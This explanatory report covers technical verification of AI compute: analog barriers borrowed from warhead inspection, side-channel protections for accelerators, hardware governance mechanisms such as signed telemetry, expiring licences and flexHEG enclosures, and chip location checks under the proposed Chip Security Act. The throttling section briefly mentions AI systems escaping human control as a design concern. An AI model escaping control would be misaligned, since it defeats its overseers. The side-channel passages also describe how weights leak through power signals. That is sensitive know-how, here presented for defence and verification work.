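Both sides have to trust the barrier. The owner worries that it leaks secrets, and the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show a pass. Neither side can fully check a modern chip, because it has millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a barrier built from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, with no digital processor or software. The barrier counts only the neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. The full signal, which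 might contain secrets, passes through only 15 of the parts.

Even those counts could reveal something about the warhead, so the design adds a uranium foil whose thickness the inspector doesn't know. The fraction of neutrons that gets through the foil and the object is roughly

$$T = e^{-(a+m)},$$

where *a* is the absorption by the object and *m* the absorption by the foil. If 13.5% get through, *a* + *m* is 2, but the inspector can't tell whether *a* is 1.2 or 0.5. If the reference warhead gives the same count behind the same foil, its *a* must be about the same. The inspector learns that the objects match without learning the value.

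The researchers distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which they used as a stand-in for a fake. They do not settle how the two sides would certify the parts, and the detector and cables would also need checking.

### Where the comparison with AI chips holds

Kimpson's signature check is much like a template, because it compares a chip's current with recordings of declared work. A test for the dip at the optimizer update, or for a total number of operations, is closer to an attribute. The detectors also need only a few numbers from each recording. In Kimpson's experiment, the method reduced about a million readings per five-second window to 25 numbers, then to one score, and finally to a flag or no flag. A barrier could do these steps inside a sealed box and delete the recording.

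A box that someone has tampered with could leak secrets even if it only gives a yes/no answer every second. At one bit a second, leaking a 200-gigabyte model would take about 50,000 years, but leaking a 32-byte encryption key would take just over four minutes. At one answer a day, the key would take 256 days, so an operator would want the box to report as rarely as the agreement allows.

The biggest difficulty in applying this idea to data centres is finding a trustworthy reference. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests picking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. That warhead is probably real, because the country's deterrent depends on it. A surprise recording in a data centre doesn't provide the same assurance, because the presence of real customers may guarantee that the chips are serving users, but not that they are doing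 nothing else.

Attributes are also less reliable for AI than for nuclear weapons. As far as Yan and Glaser know, every nuclear weapon contains kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. AI training has no equally dependable feature that a power sensor can measure, because operators can smooth out the regular power swings of a large run for ordinary engineering reasons.

The inspector also has to measure for much longer. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no physical traces, so a visitor can't look at a chip and tell what it did last month. A barrier for AI chips would have to run continuously in the operator's building, whereas a warhead barrier may need to work for only one inspection. The chip barrier's analysis would also be harder to build from simple parts. Kimpson's check uses 500 decision trees, which would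 be awkward to make from resistors and transistors, so the two sides would probably have to trust a digital processor.

A bare "fail" also gives an inspector little to investigate. In Baker and colleagues' work, the mildest response to an alarm is to ask the operator for clarification, but once the recording is deleted, the inspector can't check the operator's explanation against it. If the box keeps recordings, the operator will want a say in when anyone may open them.

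An article in War on the Rocks calls the arms-control analogy "methodological, not strategic". It can help identify what inspectors must observe and what else they would learn, but it can't create a shared interest in restraint. Arms control also has ways to reduce the need for sensitive measurements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that some agreements require regulated items to be easy to tell apart and restrict where equipment may be. An AI agreement could similarly keep training and inference in separate buildings, so that inspectors have fewer kinds of work to distinguish in each.

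### Protections and what they cost

An operator can also make the chips leak less. Mohammadi and colleagues review the main protections against power and electromagnetic side channels:

| Protection | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Combines secret values with random numbers during the calculation and removes them afterwards | Slower work and moderately higher power use |
| Balanced logic | Switches the same number of bits whatever the data | Larger and slower chips |
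| Shuffling | Changes the order of operations at random | Slower work and higher power use |
| Added noise | Adds artificial variation to power draw or emissions | Higher power use |
| Shielding and filters | Block emissions or smooth the power signal | Expensive equipment, but little delay |

Horvath and colleagues expect masking or shuffling to make weight recovery much harder, and they say metal shielding would stop leakage to a distant antenna. Shielding helps less against someone who can put a probe directly on the chip.

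Most of these methods need changes to the hardware or to the tools that prepare programs for it, so an operator can't just add them to existing chips. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) looked for a protection that would work on an unmodified Google Edge TPU, the small chip from which their group had earlier recovered layer settings. They train several versions of a layer, with different weights that do the same job, and the chip picks one at random for each input. An attacker who averages many recordings therefore combines signals from different weights.

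To measure the leakage, the researchers compared recordings made with one fixed input and with random inputs:

$$t = \frac{\mu_f-\mu_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N_f+\sigma_r^2/N_r}}.$$

For each group, μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and *N* the number of recordings. By convention, |*t*| above 4.5 counts as a leak. Switching between versions raises the variances but leaves the difference between the averages about the same, so |*t*| falls.

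In a small two-layer network, using two versions reduced the highest *t* in the second layer from 312 to 101. An attacker would need about 9.5 times as many recordings to get back to 312, because *t* grows with the square root of the number of recordings. In the first layer, the highest *t* fell only from 155 to 152, because much of that layer's leakage comes from the input, and the method protects weights but not users' data.

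With eight very different versions, *t* fell below 4.5 for most of the second layer's signal, but this test used only 20,000 recordings. If *t* is 4 with 20,000 recordings, it will be about 28 with a million. An inspector's sensor could record a million decode steps in less than a day, although real users' inputs would vary far more than those in the test.

The protection also slows the chip down. For EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, Kurian and colleagues protected only the first two layers, with three versions of each. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points and the model grew by 4%, but each image took 62.0 milliseconds instead of 19.5, and training took 2.7 times as long. At that speed, the company with 30,000 accelerators would need about 95,000 to serve the same users. The slowdown might be much smaller on other chips, which, unlike the Edge TPU, can skip the versions they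 aren't using.

This is probably the wrong protection for an operator facing an inspector to adopt first. It protects the weights, which are the secret a slow sensor is least likely to reveal, and it assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture.

### Whether protection weakens inspection

None of these researchers tested whether protections against theft also make training harder to detect. The closest evidence is Kimpson's signature check, which still flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of disguised training. That is encouraging, but the disguises were not designed to keep a model secret, and the declared work ran without any protection.

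A protection's effect on inspection probably depends on which part of the signal it changes. Masking hides individual numbers, so it should leave the dip at the optimizer update and the pulse of a large run mostly intact. A filter that removes everything above 20 kilohertz should also do the inspector little harm, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training and inference differed most clearly below 200 hertz. Noise below 200 hertz would hinder both the thief and the inspector.

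Balanced logic might even help a verifier. In the A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, the energy of an operation depended mostly on the numbers in the matrices, and the resulting uncertainty in energy per operation left a lot of room for hidden computation. A chip whose power didn't depend on the data would reduce that uncertainty, although nobody has tested this by building a large AI accelerator with balanced logic.

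Other protections conflict with inspection. Metal shielding around a rack would block the radio emissions a verifier might use to measure the clock speed, unless the antenna was inside the shield. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest dummy computation to hide which experts are active, but the extra operations would make it harder to account for a chip's total work. They also suggest removing or securing nearby sensors, which is a sensible precaution against spying, but the inspector's own sensors would have to be exempt.

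A protection may change the power pattern of declared work even if it leaves training easy to recognise. The verifier would then need new reference recordings, so an operator would do best to install any protections before the inspectors make the first recordings.

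## Governance mechanisms built into the hardware

A verifier that uses its own sensors has to install, seal and guard them in the operator's building. It could avoid some of this work if the AI hardware produced evidence that the operator couldn't alter. O'Gara and colleagues use the term hardware-enabled mechanism for any function in AI hardware that serves a policy goal, such as transparency or export control. This hardware can be an accelerator, a network card or a switch. Some mechanisms need new chips, while others could run on today's chips after an update to their firmware, the low-level code that operates a device.

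### How much exists today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by function and rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as a product or working prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas without a clear way to build them.

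| Function | Number | Deployable, at least in one form | Requiring R&D, at least in one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: showing what chips are doing | 7 | Cloud companies' records, workload classification, power monitoring, trade data | Operation counters and location tracking built into the chip |
| Verification: confirming a claim about their use | 6 | Physical inspection | Attested workloads, proof of training, flexHEG, attestation that resists a state |
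| Enforcement: preventing or penalising forbidden use | 7 | Cloud access control, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment, reporting of large training runs | Off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by the chip |

Nine mechanisms are deployable in at least one form. These are mostly administrative measures, and none needs a new chip. Nine mechanisms require R&D in at least one form, and about seven of those would need new or modified hardware in their strongest form. The other two, attested workloads and proof of training, could build on firmware and existing security features.

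Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari's maturity ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, so chipmakers' unpublished work may be further along.

### Signed telemetry

The main weakness of telemetry is that the operator's software delivers it. Attestation would let the chip sign its readings so that a verifier could detect any later change. O'Gara and colleagues describe the process for a reading such as the number of clock cycles:

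1. The chip generates a private key, which stays inside it, and a matching public key, which the verifier receives in advance.
2. The chip's meter records the clock cycles, and protected code collects the reading.
3. A security module on the chip signs the reading with the private key.
4. The verifier receives the reading and the signature, and checks them with the public key.

The protected code runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the server's operating system can't read or alter. The verifier also has to know which code is running there, because altered code could get false readings signed. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains how AMD's server processors let a verifier check this. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs the fingerprint together with any data the software attaches. The verifier compares the fingerprint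 with that of the approved software. If the attached data included a random number the verifier had just sent, the operator couldn't pass off an old report as new.

NVIDIA's H100 already has many of the parts needed for hardware governance mechanisms. A 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues describes keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory, a firmware check at start-up, and signed attestation reports. The H100 also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers. But NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them too vulnerable to firmware changes for use against a determined operator. They are better suited to domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

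Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier assumes that the operator reports honestly. Signed readings would remove the need to assume this, but they wouldn't lower the classifier's false-alarm rate of about 3%. A signed clock reading would also give the verifier the clock speed it needs for the tighter limit on hidden computation that Kimpson and colleagues calculated.

A signed count of operations would be better still, because the verifier would no longer have to estimate operations from energy. The counter would have to run continuously without slowing the chip, which NVIDIA's profiler can't do. O'Gara and colleagues list which meter to use as an open research question.

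A signature protects a reading only after the chip signs it. A GPU's power sensor is separate from the chip, so someone who altered the sensor could make an unaltered chip sign a false value. The verifier also needs an independent list of the operator's chips, since the operator could submit valid reports from 25,000 accelerators and leave out another 5,000.

### Signed records of a workload

Attestation can also cover the work that the hardware does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system from EQTY Lab that creates a signed record of a training run. Keys in the server's processor and GPU sign a list of the software present at the start. A temporary key signs all the code and data that the operator loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures and see how the operator trained the model.

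To avoid showing the auditor the code and data, software inside the protected environment could check the record and give the verifier only a signed certificate, much like the pass-or-fail display in warhead inspections. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such software could scan the code and usage data, check a specific claim by the developer, or accept jobs only through a restricted programming interface.

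A specific claim is probably easiest to check when it concerns the amount of computation. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations, so the software could add up

$$N = \sum_i 2\,m_i k_i n_i$$

over all the matrix multiplications in a run. It needs the sizes of the matrices but not the numbers in them, and the certificate could state only that *N* was below 10²⁶. The total would include the repeated calculations that the usual six-operation rule leaves out.

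These records would complement a power meter by confirming that the declared work ran. They can't rule out undeclared work, because the operator can run other jobs on machines without the recording software.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that NVIDIA's protected environment worked only within a single server, and that NVIDIA did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. They thought the existing technology might be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it, but probably not against a state with unrestricted access to the hardware.

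### Licences that expire

Kulp and colleagues also proposed offline licensing, which limits how much work a chip can do. A regulator signs a digital licence for a certain amount of work, such as a number of clock cycles, and the operator loads it onto the chip. The chip checks the signature, and a meter counts down the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until the operator loads a new licence.

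Each licence contains the identity number of one chip, so the operator can't use it on another. It also has a serial number higher than that of the chip's previous licence, which stops the operator from loading an old one again. The verifier can add up the licences to get the most work the chips could have done, so it doesn't need any readings.

O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for metering clock cycles, which are easy to count and harder to tamper with than other measures. An A100 does at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations in 1.41 billion cycles, or about 221,000 per cycle. Limiting cycles therefore limits the number of operations, however much energy each one takes.

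But the meter also counts down when the chip serves users. Suppose the company with 30,000 accelerators uses A100s, and the regulator issues just enough cycles for all of them together to do 10²⁶ operations. Each chip gets 1.5 × 10¹⁶ cycles, which last 124 days at full clock speed. After that, the company would need new licences even if it had never trained a model, and the regulator would have to decide whether to issue them. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on evidence of permitted use, which would have to come from somewhere other than the licence.

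Intel's On Demand product already uses licences to unlock processor features. In the RAND version for AI chips, a GPU without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance, so 30,000 unlicensed GPUs would have the computing power of 300 licensed ones.

The most detailed circuit design that Ansari reviews has thousands of small security blocks, each of which checks licences and controls an essential part of the chip. A chip with 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors for security, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough to include protection against physical attacks. Nobody has yet manufactured the design.

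### Links between chips

The data an accelerator exchanges with other chips reveals more about a large training run than the chip's own computation, which may look like ordinary matrix multiplication. This is why Baker and colleagues included network taps among their layers of verification. A tap could give the verifier either a copy of the traffic or a signed summary of which chips exchanged data and how much.

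Petrie and Aarne propose a stronger version called an interlock, which sits on the link so that all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the accelerator's own reports. A modified network card could serve as the interlock, and data centres can already fit cards from different makers. The card would intercept only traffic between servers, not traffic on the faster links within them.

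An interlock could also use encryption to control which chips work together. The operator declares the connections it wants, and each interlock checks the list, possibly with an outside authority. The interlock then encrypts its outgoing data and gives the key only to approved recipients. The authority receives a list of the connected chips, which it can compare with the operator's declaration.

Encryption takes about 75 operations per byte by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with other GPUs in its server, so the cost as a share of its peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second is

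$$\frac{75 \times 900\times10^9}{1.98\times10^{15}} \approx 3.4\%.$$

Encrypting only the slower connection to the broader network would take about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption instead, and the H100 already has some for its connection to the server's CPU.

Some proposals would limit the links as well as monitor them. In a "fixed set", chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the set. One proposal Ansari describes would limit data exchange with outside chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second. The gradients for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights take up 140 gigabytes, which a single link could carry in 0.16 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second, or in 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing ordinary supercomputing.

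Such limits may also lose their effect as developers learn to train with less communication. They have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, and in one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. O'Gara and colleagues add that fixed sets are a practical problem because chips in large clusters often fail and engineers have to replace them.

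### A secure processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) present in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It puts one or more accelerators in a sealed enclosure with a small computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions for the accelerators go through this processor, which can also read some of the accelerators' internal state.

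Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. The guarantee processors in a cluster count the operations on their own accelerators, exchange the results over encrypted links and add them up. The verifier receives a signed statement that the training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but not the exact number, the code or the weights. The processors could also enforce the limit by stopping a run that exceeds it.

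The rules are software, so the parties could change them without replacing the chips. Depending on the agreement, an update might need approval from the owner alone or from several governments. The guarantee processor could block the accelerator unless the operator installed an update every three months or so.

An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that any attempt to bypass the check, even by sophisticated tampering, permanently disable the chip before it could succeed. Petrie and Aarne require this only for promises about future use. An operator that openly abandons an agreement might not care whether inspectors find a broken seal, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before the operator can get around the rules. Tamper evidence is enough for verifying past work, because inspectors who find a broken seal know they can no longer rely on that chip's records.

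Seals and cameras like those that inspectors use for nuclear material could provide evidence of tampering. The enclosure wall could also contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties generate the chip's secret key. Cutting the mesh would change those properties and destroy the key, so the chip could no longer sign valid statements. An enclosure that responds to tampering needs sensors, a battery, and a way to erase keys or burn out circuits.

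When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four commercial devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. But those devices protect cryptographic processors, and an enclosure for AI chips would also have to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into even the best current enclosures, although they couldn't estimate the cost per device.

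A larger enclosure, such as a whole rack, would be easier to design, but one successful break-in would expose many chips, and one failed part might force engineers to open it. Some flexHEG parts could fit existing servers. An early prototype uses detailed power measurements, which can reveal a mismatch with the chip's own reports.

### Throttling AI work through the chip's memory

An expiring licence or an off-switch can stop everything on a chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) instead propose circuits that would slow AI work by a chosen amount while the chip is running. Because they are concerned about AI systems that escape human control as well as people who misuse them, their design would prevent any software on the machine from changing the settings.

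The circuits restrict the chip's memory system, mainly the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for the whole chip. The researchers tested ten possible controls on a simulated A100 and chose four. The table gives the loss of speed at the most severe setting, which leaves one-eighth of the resource or multiplies the delay by eight.

| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
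|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay before the L2 cache responds | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 responses per second | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's shared memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss means the work takes five times as long. Prefill reuses the same data, so with a smaller cache the chip has to fetch it repeatedly from main memory. Decode makes little use of cached data, but it has too little arithmetic to do while it waits for data to arrive, so a longer delay slows it down. The trends were similar when the researchers combined the main operations of three large language models.

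Two controls that each halve a chip's speed would together cut it to a quarter if their effects were independent. Most pairs slowed the chip less than independent effects would, because both controls restricted the same bottleneck. Combining a smaller cache with slower main memory slowed it more, because a chip with less cache depends more on main memory.

The controls take effect quickly. The smaller cache took the longest to settle, at about 80,000 clock cycles. The paper gives this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 gigahertz it is only 57 microseconds. Each control needs at most about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), a tiny addition to a chip with billions of transistors.

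The researchers tested six non-AI sample programs from areas such as graphics and scientific computing, and most slowed down much less than the AI work. The main exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores, by comparison, slowed almost every program. However, the circuits don't detect whether a program is AI, so a scientific program built on large matrix multiplications would probably slow down as much as a language model.

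These results come from simulations of inference on one chip design, and nobody has built the circuits into a GPU. The simulations didn't cover training, which would probably slow down much as prefill does because both multiply large matrices. It is also undecided what would trigger the throttling, which could be a detector on the chip or a signed order from an outside authority. The mechanism would give a verifier no new information about a workload, but a regulator could use it as the throttle in a licensing scheme.

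### Keys, firmware and seals

Signed telemetry, workload records and flexHEG statements all depend on the same few protections:

| Protection | What it has to ensure | What could happen if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | Only the chip can sign its reports | The operator could sign invented readings |
| Secure boot | The chip starts only with firmware that its maker has signed | Altered firmware could send false readings for signature |
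| Rollback protection | Nobody can reinstall old firmware | The operator could exploit flaws that the maker had already fixed |
| Tamper evidence | Nobody can change the hardware unnoticed | An altered sensor could feed false values to an intact chip |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that attestation depends on an up-to-date list of approved software and on trust in the chip's maker. That trust is a particular problem between rival states, because the maker signs the firmware and vouches for the keys. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections behind existing attestation systems, so a valid signature is strong evidence but not proof.

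How strong the protections have to be depends on the operator. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish operators that make little effort to cheat, those that would spend heavily but fear being caught, and those that don't care who finds out. Tamper evidence can deter the first two groups but not the third. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard for treaties, because even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. The greater danger is that a state inserts a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which could affect every chip in a production run.

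Sampling makes tamper evidence more useful against large training runs. If a company had tampered with 4,030 of its 30,000 chips, the number in Shavit's example of a year-long run, a random inspection of 32 chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one that had been altered. The inspectors would still have to recognise the damage, and this method wouldn't reveal a flaw introduced at the factory.

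### Objections and replies

Early advocates saw these mechanisms partly as a way to improve export controls. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government fund research on the mechanisms and reward chipmakers for adopting them. CNAS (2024) proposed that exported chips with an agreed set of security features be exempt from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests enforcing export rules through fixed sets and offline licensing, with extra time for mechanisms that need years of research. Kulp and colleagues' RAND report also called for more research into keeping the mechanisms secure in an adversary's hands.

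O'Gara and colleagues make a more cautious case, based on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They argue that researchers should develop the tools now so that governments can decide later whether to use them. Waiting until a treaty needs them could be too late, because new hardware takes years to reach data centres.

**Security.** A processor that can read all of an accelerator's data would be an attractive target for spies, and someone who gained control of a licensing system could shut down data centres. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the flexHEG design for outside experts to examine, and keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne also suggest comparing randomly chosen chips with the published design, or using three processors from different makers that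 vote on each decision. They acknowledge that extra processors could add a new risk, because a single compromised one might be able to sabotage the chip. Compulsory updates would still be a danger even with a separate tamper response, since a missed update could also stop the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support. For a company with $900 million of GPUs, that would be $9–18 million, $45 million, or $180 million. These figures are targets for designers, not measured costs. Disruption may matter more than the price of the parts, because a false tamper alarm could permanently disable a working accelerator.

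**Misuse by governments.** Ansari warns that oppressive governments could use the mechanisms for surveillance, and that a few chip-producing states, especially the United States, could gain power over everyone else's computing. Petrie and colleagues reply that rules could require the approval of several major states, and that a version that only verifies, without enforcement, would give governments no new power to coerce. Joint approval would protect states from one another, but it would protect citizens and companies less if the governments agreed among themselves. The verification-only version could still make surveillance cheaper, even if determined governments can already carry it out.

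Ansari cites sceptics who argue that AI is just one use of distributed computing, so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG would reach only the largest AI projects and that intelligence agencies would have to look for smaller ones. They also accept that a chip can't detect whether someone searching for flaws in a computer system intends to repair or exploit them.

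O'Gara and colleagues point out that the stock of chips without built-in governance mechanisms grows with every year of delay, so they favour methods that work on existing hardware, such as firmware updates or added components. Petrie and Aarne reply that old chips soon become uncompetitive for the largest projects. They estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years and that the new chips would take another 2.7–3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the changeover would finish between 2030 and 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing slowed, and operators could keep using the older chips for inference and smaller training runs.

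## Chip location checks and the law

A location check is closer to becoming law than any other check that could run on an AI chip. American export controls depend largely on which country a chip is in and who receives it, while a limit on training depends on what the chip computes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. A GPU that NVIDIA can legally sell to a cloud company in Malaysia may be illegal to resell in China, and BIS has few ways to find out where it went after the sale.

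Large-scale smuggling defeats the controls. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Justice Department has accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of NVIDIA chips to a company that sent them on to China. At $30,000 each, that would be about 83,000 GPUs, almost three times as many as a company with 30,000 accelerators owns. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes other routes, through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

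American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites Reuters. A tracker follows only one shipment, and anyone who unpacks the server can remove it. A check that runs on the chip could continue for as long as the chip is in use. It is also less intrusive for the operator than most other forms of inspection, because nobody has to see code or weights or record the chip's power use.

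### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips in data centres because its signals often can't get through the walls and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its private key and sends back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

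No signal travels faster than light, and the message has to cover the distance twice. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip can be no further away than

$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a chip should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is about 30 kilometres away in Singapore. The reply takes 6 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 300 × 6 / 2 = 900 kilometres from the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

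The answer is correct but very coarse, since the limit is 30 times the real distance. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the round trip to Johor would take 0.3 milliseconds along a straight cable. The other 5.7 milliseconds come from detours in the cable, the routers along the way and the time the chip takes to sign the message. In heavy network traffic, a reply from the same chip in the same place might take 15 milliseconds. The limit would then be 2,250 kilometres, which includes Hainan. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, because these delays only add time. Using several landmarks also helps, since the chip has to be within the limit for each of them.

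The method's errors suit export controls. A slow network can make a chip in Malaysia look as if it might be in China, but a chip in China can't answer a landmark in Singapore quickly enough to appear to be in Malaysia, provided that its private key has never left it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank, therefore describes the method as hard to fool and precise enough for export enforcement, though much less precise than GPS. Operators that comply with export controls may prefer this lower precision. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the method doesn't reveal a chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

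At best, the estimate is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of 0.2 milliseconds can shift the limit by that much. An error of this size hardly matters for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it matters a great deal for telling whether someone has moved the chip to a different company's data centre in the same city.

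### Leads for inspectors

The most thorough assessment of the idea is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared ways of locating a chip by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They found signal delay and physical inspection the most feasible, ahead of video inspection and having customers mail in chips for examination. Signal delay is also more cost-effective than physical inspection, and its advantage grows with the number of chips.

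CSET recommends using the two together because a failed location check is only a lead. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a misconfigured firewall. If 1% of properly used chips failed to respond on a given day, a system covering 100,000 chips would produce 1,000 leads to follow up. The regulator still has to treat a failure to respond as suspicious, because a smuggled chip may never respond.

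The same reasoning works better for whole sites than for single chips. Epoch AI notes that Bloomberg's reporting suggested Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from NVIDIA. Ordinary network faults could hardly explain a gap that large, and regular location checks might have revealed it long before journalists did. Inspectors visiting a site would also know which chips to ask for.

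CSET concludes that a system is feasible but that its cost would not be trivial. IAPS had earlier been more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or $10 per chip for 100,000 chips. The two conclusions probably differ because CSET's system needs inspectors and a permanent organisation as well as servers.

That money would buy the government leads and raise smugglers' costs. CSET thinks this would improve enforcement, but it also warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Its position is closer to "worth considering" than to an endorsement of any particular law.

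CSET wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, because otherwise each seller could lose track of it without anyone noticing. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would have a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Companies could choose their own verification method at first, and BIS could make particular methods compulsory after a trial period.

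### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee (U.S. Congress, *S. 1705*, 2025). A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a companion version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware and small chips for devices, so it wouldn't have applied to most gaming GPUs. The draft also postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

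The original House text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered product. Later drafts are looser. A July 2025 substitute, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would allow compliance through a signal-delay check using a trusted landmark server, periodic on-site audits, certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips, or other methods the Commerce Department accepts.

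The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions.

| | As introduced in the House, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Make it possible to check reliably for illegal diversion, as far as practicable |
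| How | Any feasible and appropriate technique | The Commerce Department chooses among audits, signal-delay checks and other methods |

Under the March version, the Commerce Department could rely entirely on audits, and no chip would need a location function. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. This criticism is fair. Shavit's calculation that a few dozen random inspections could expose a large training run holds only if the operator can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose. Audits for missing chips depend on the same condition.

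Since then, the bill's best chance has been the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, lawmakers were considering three chip-security bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the Senate's version, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

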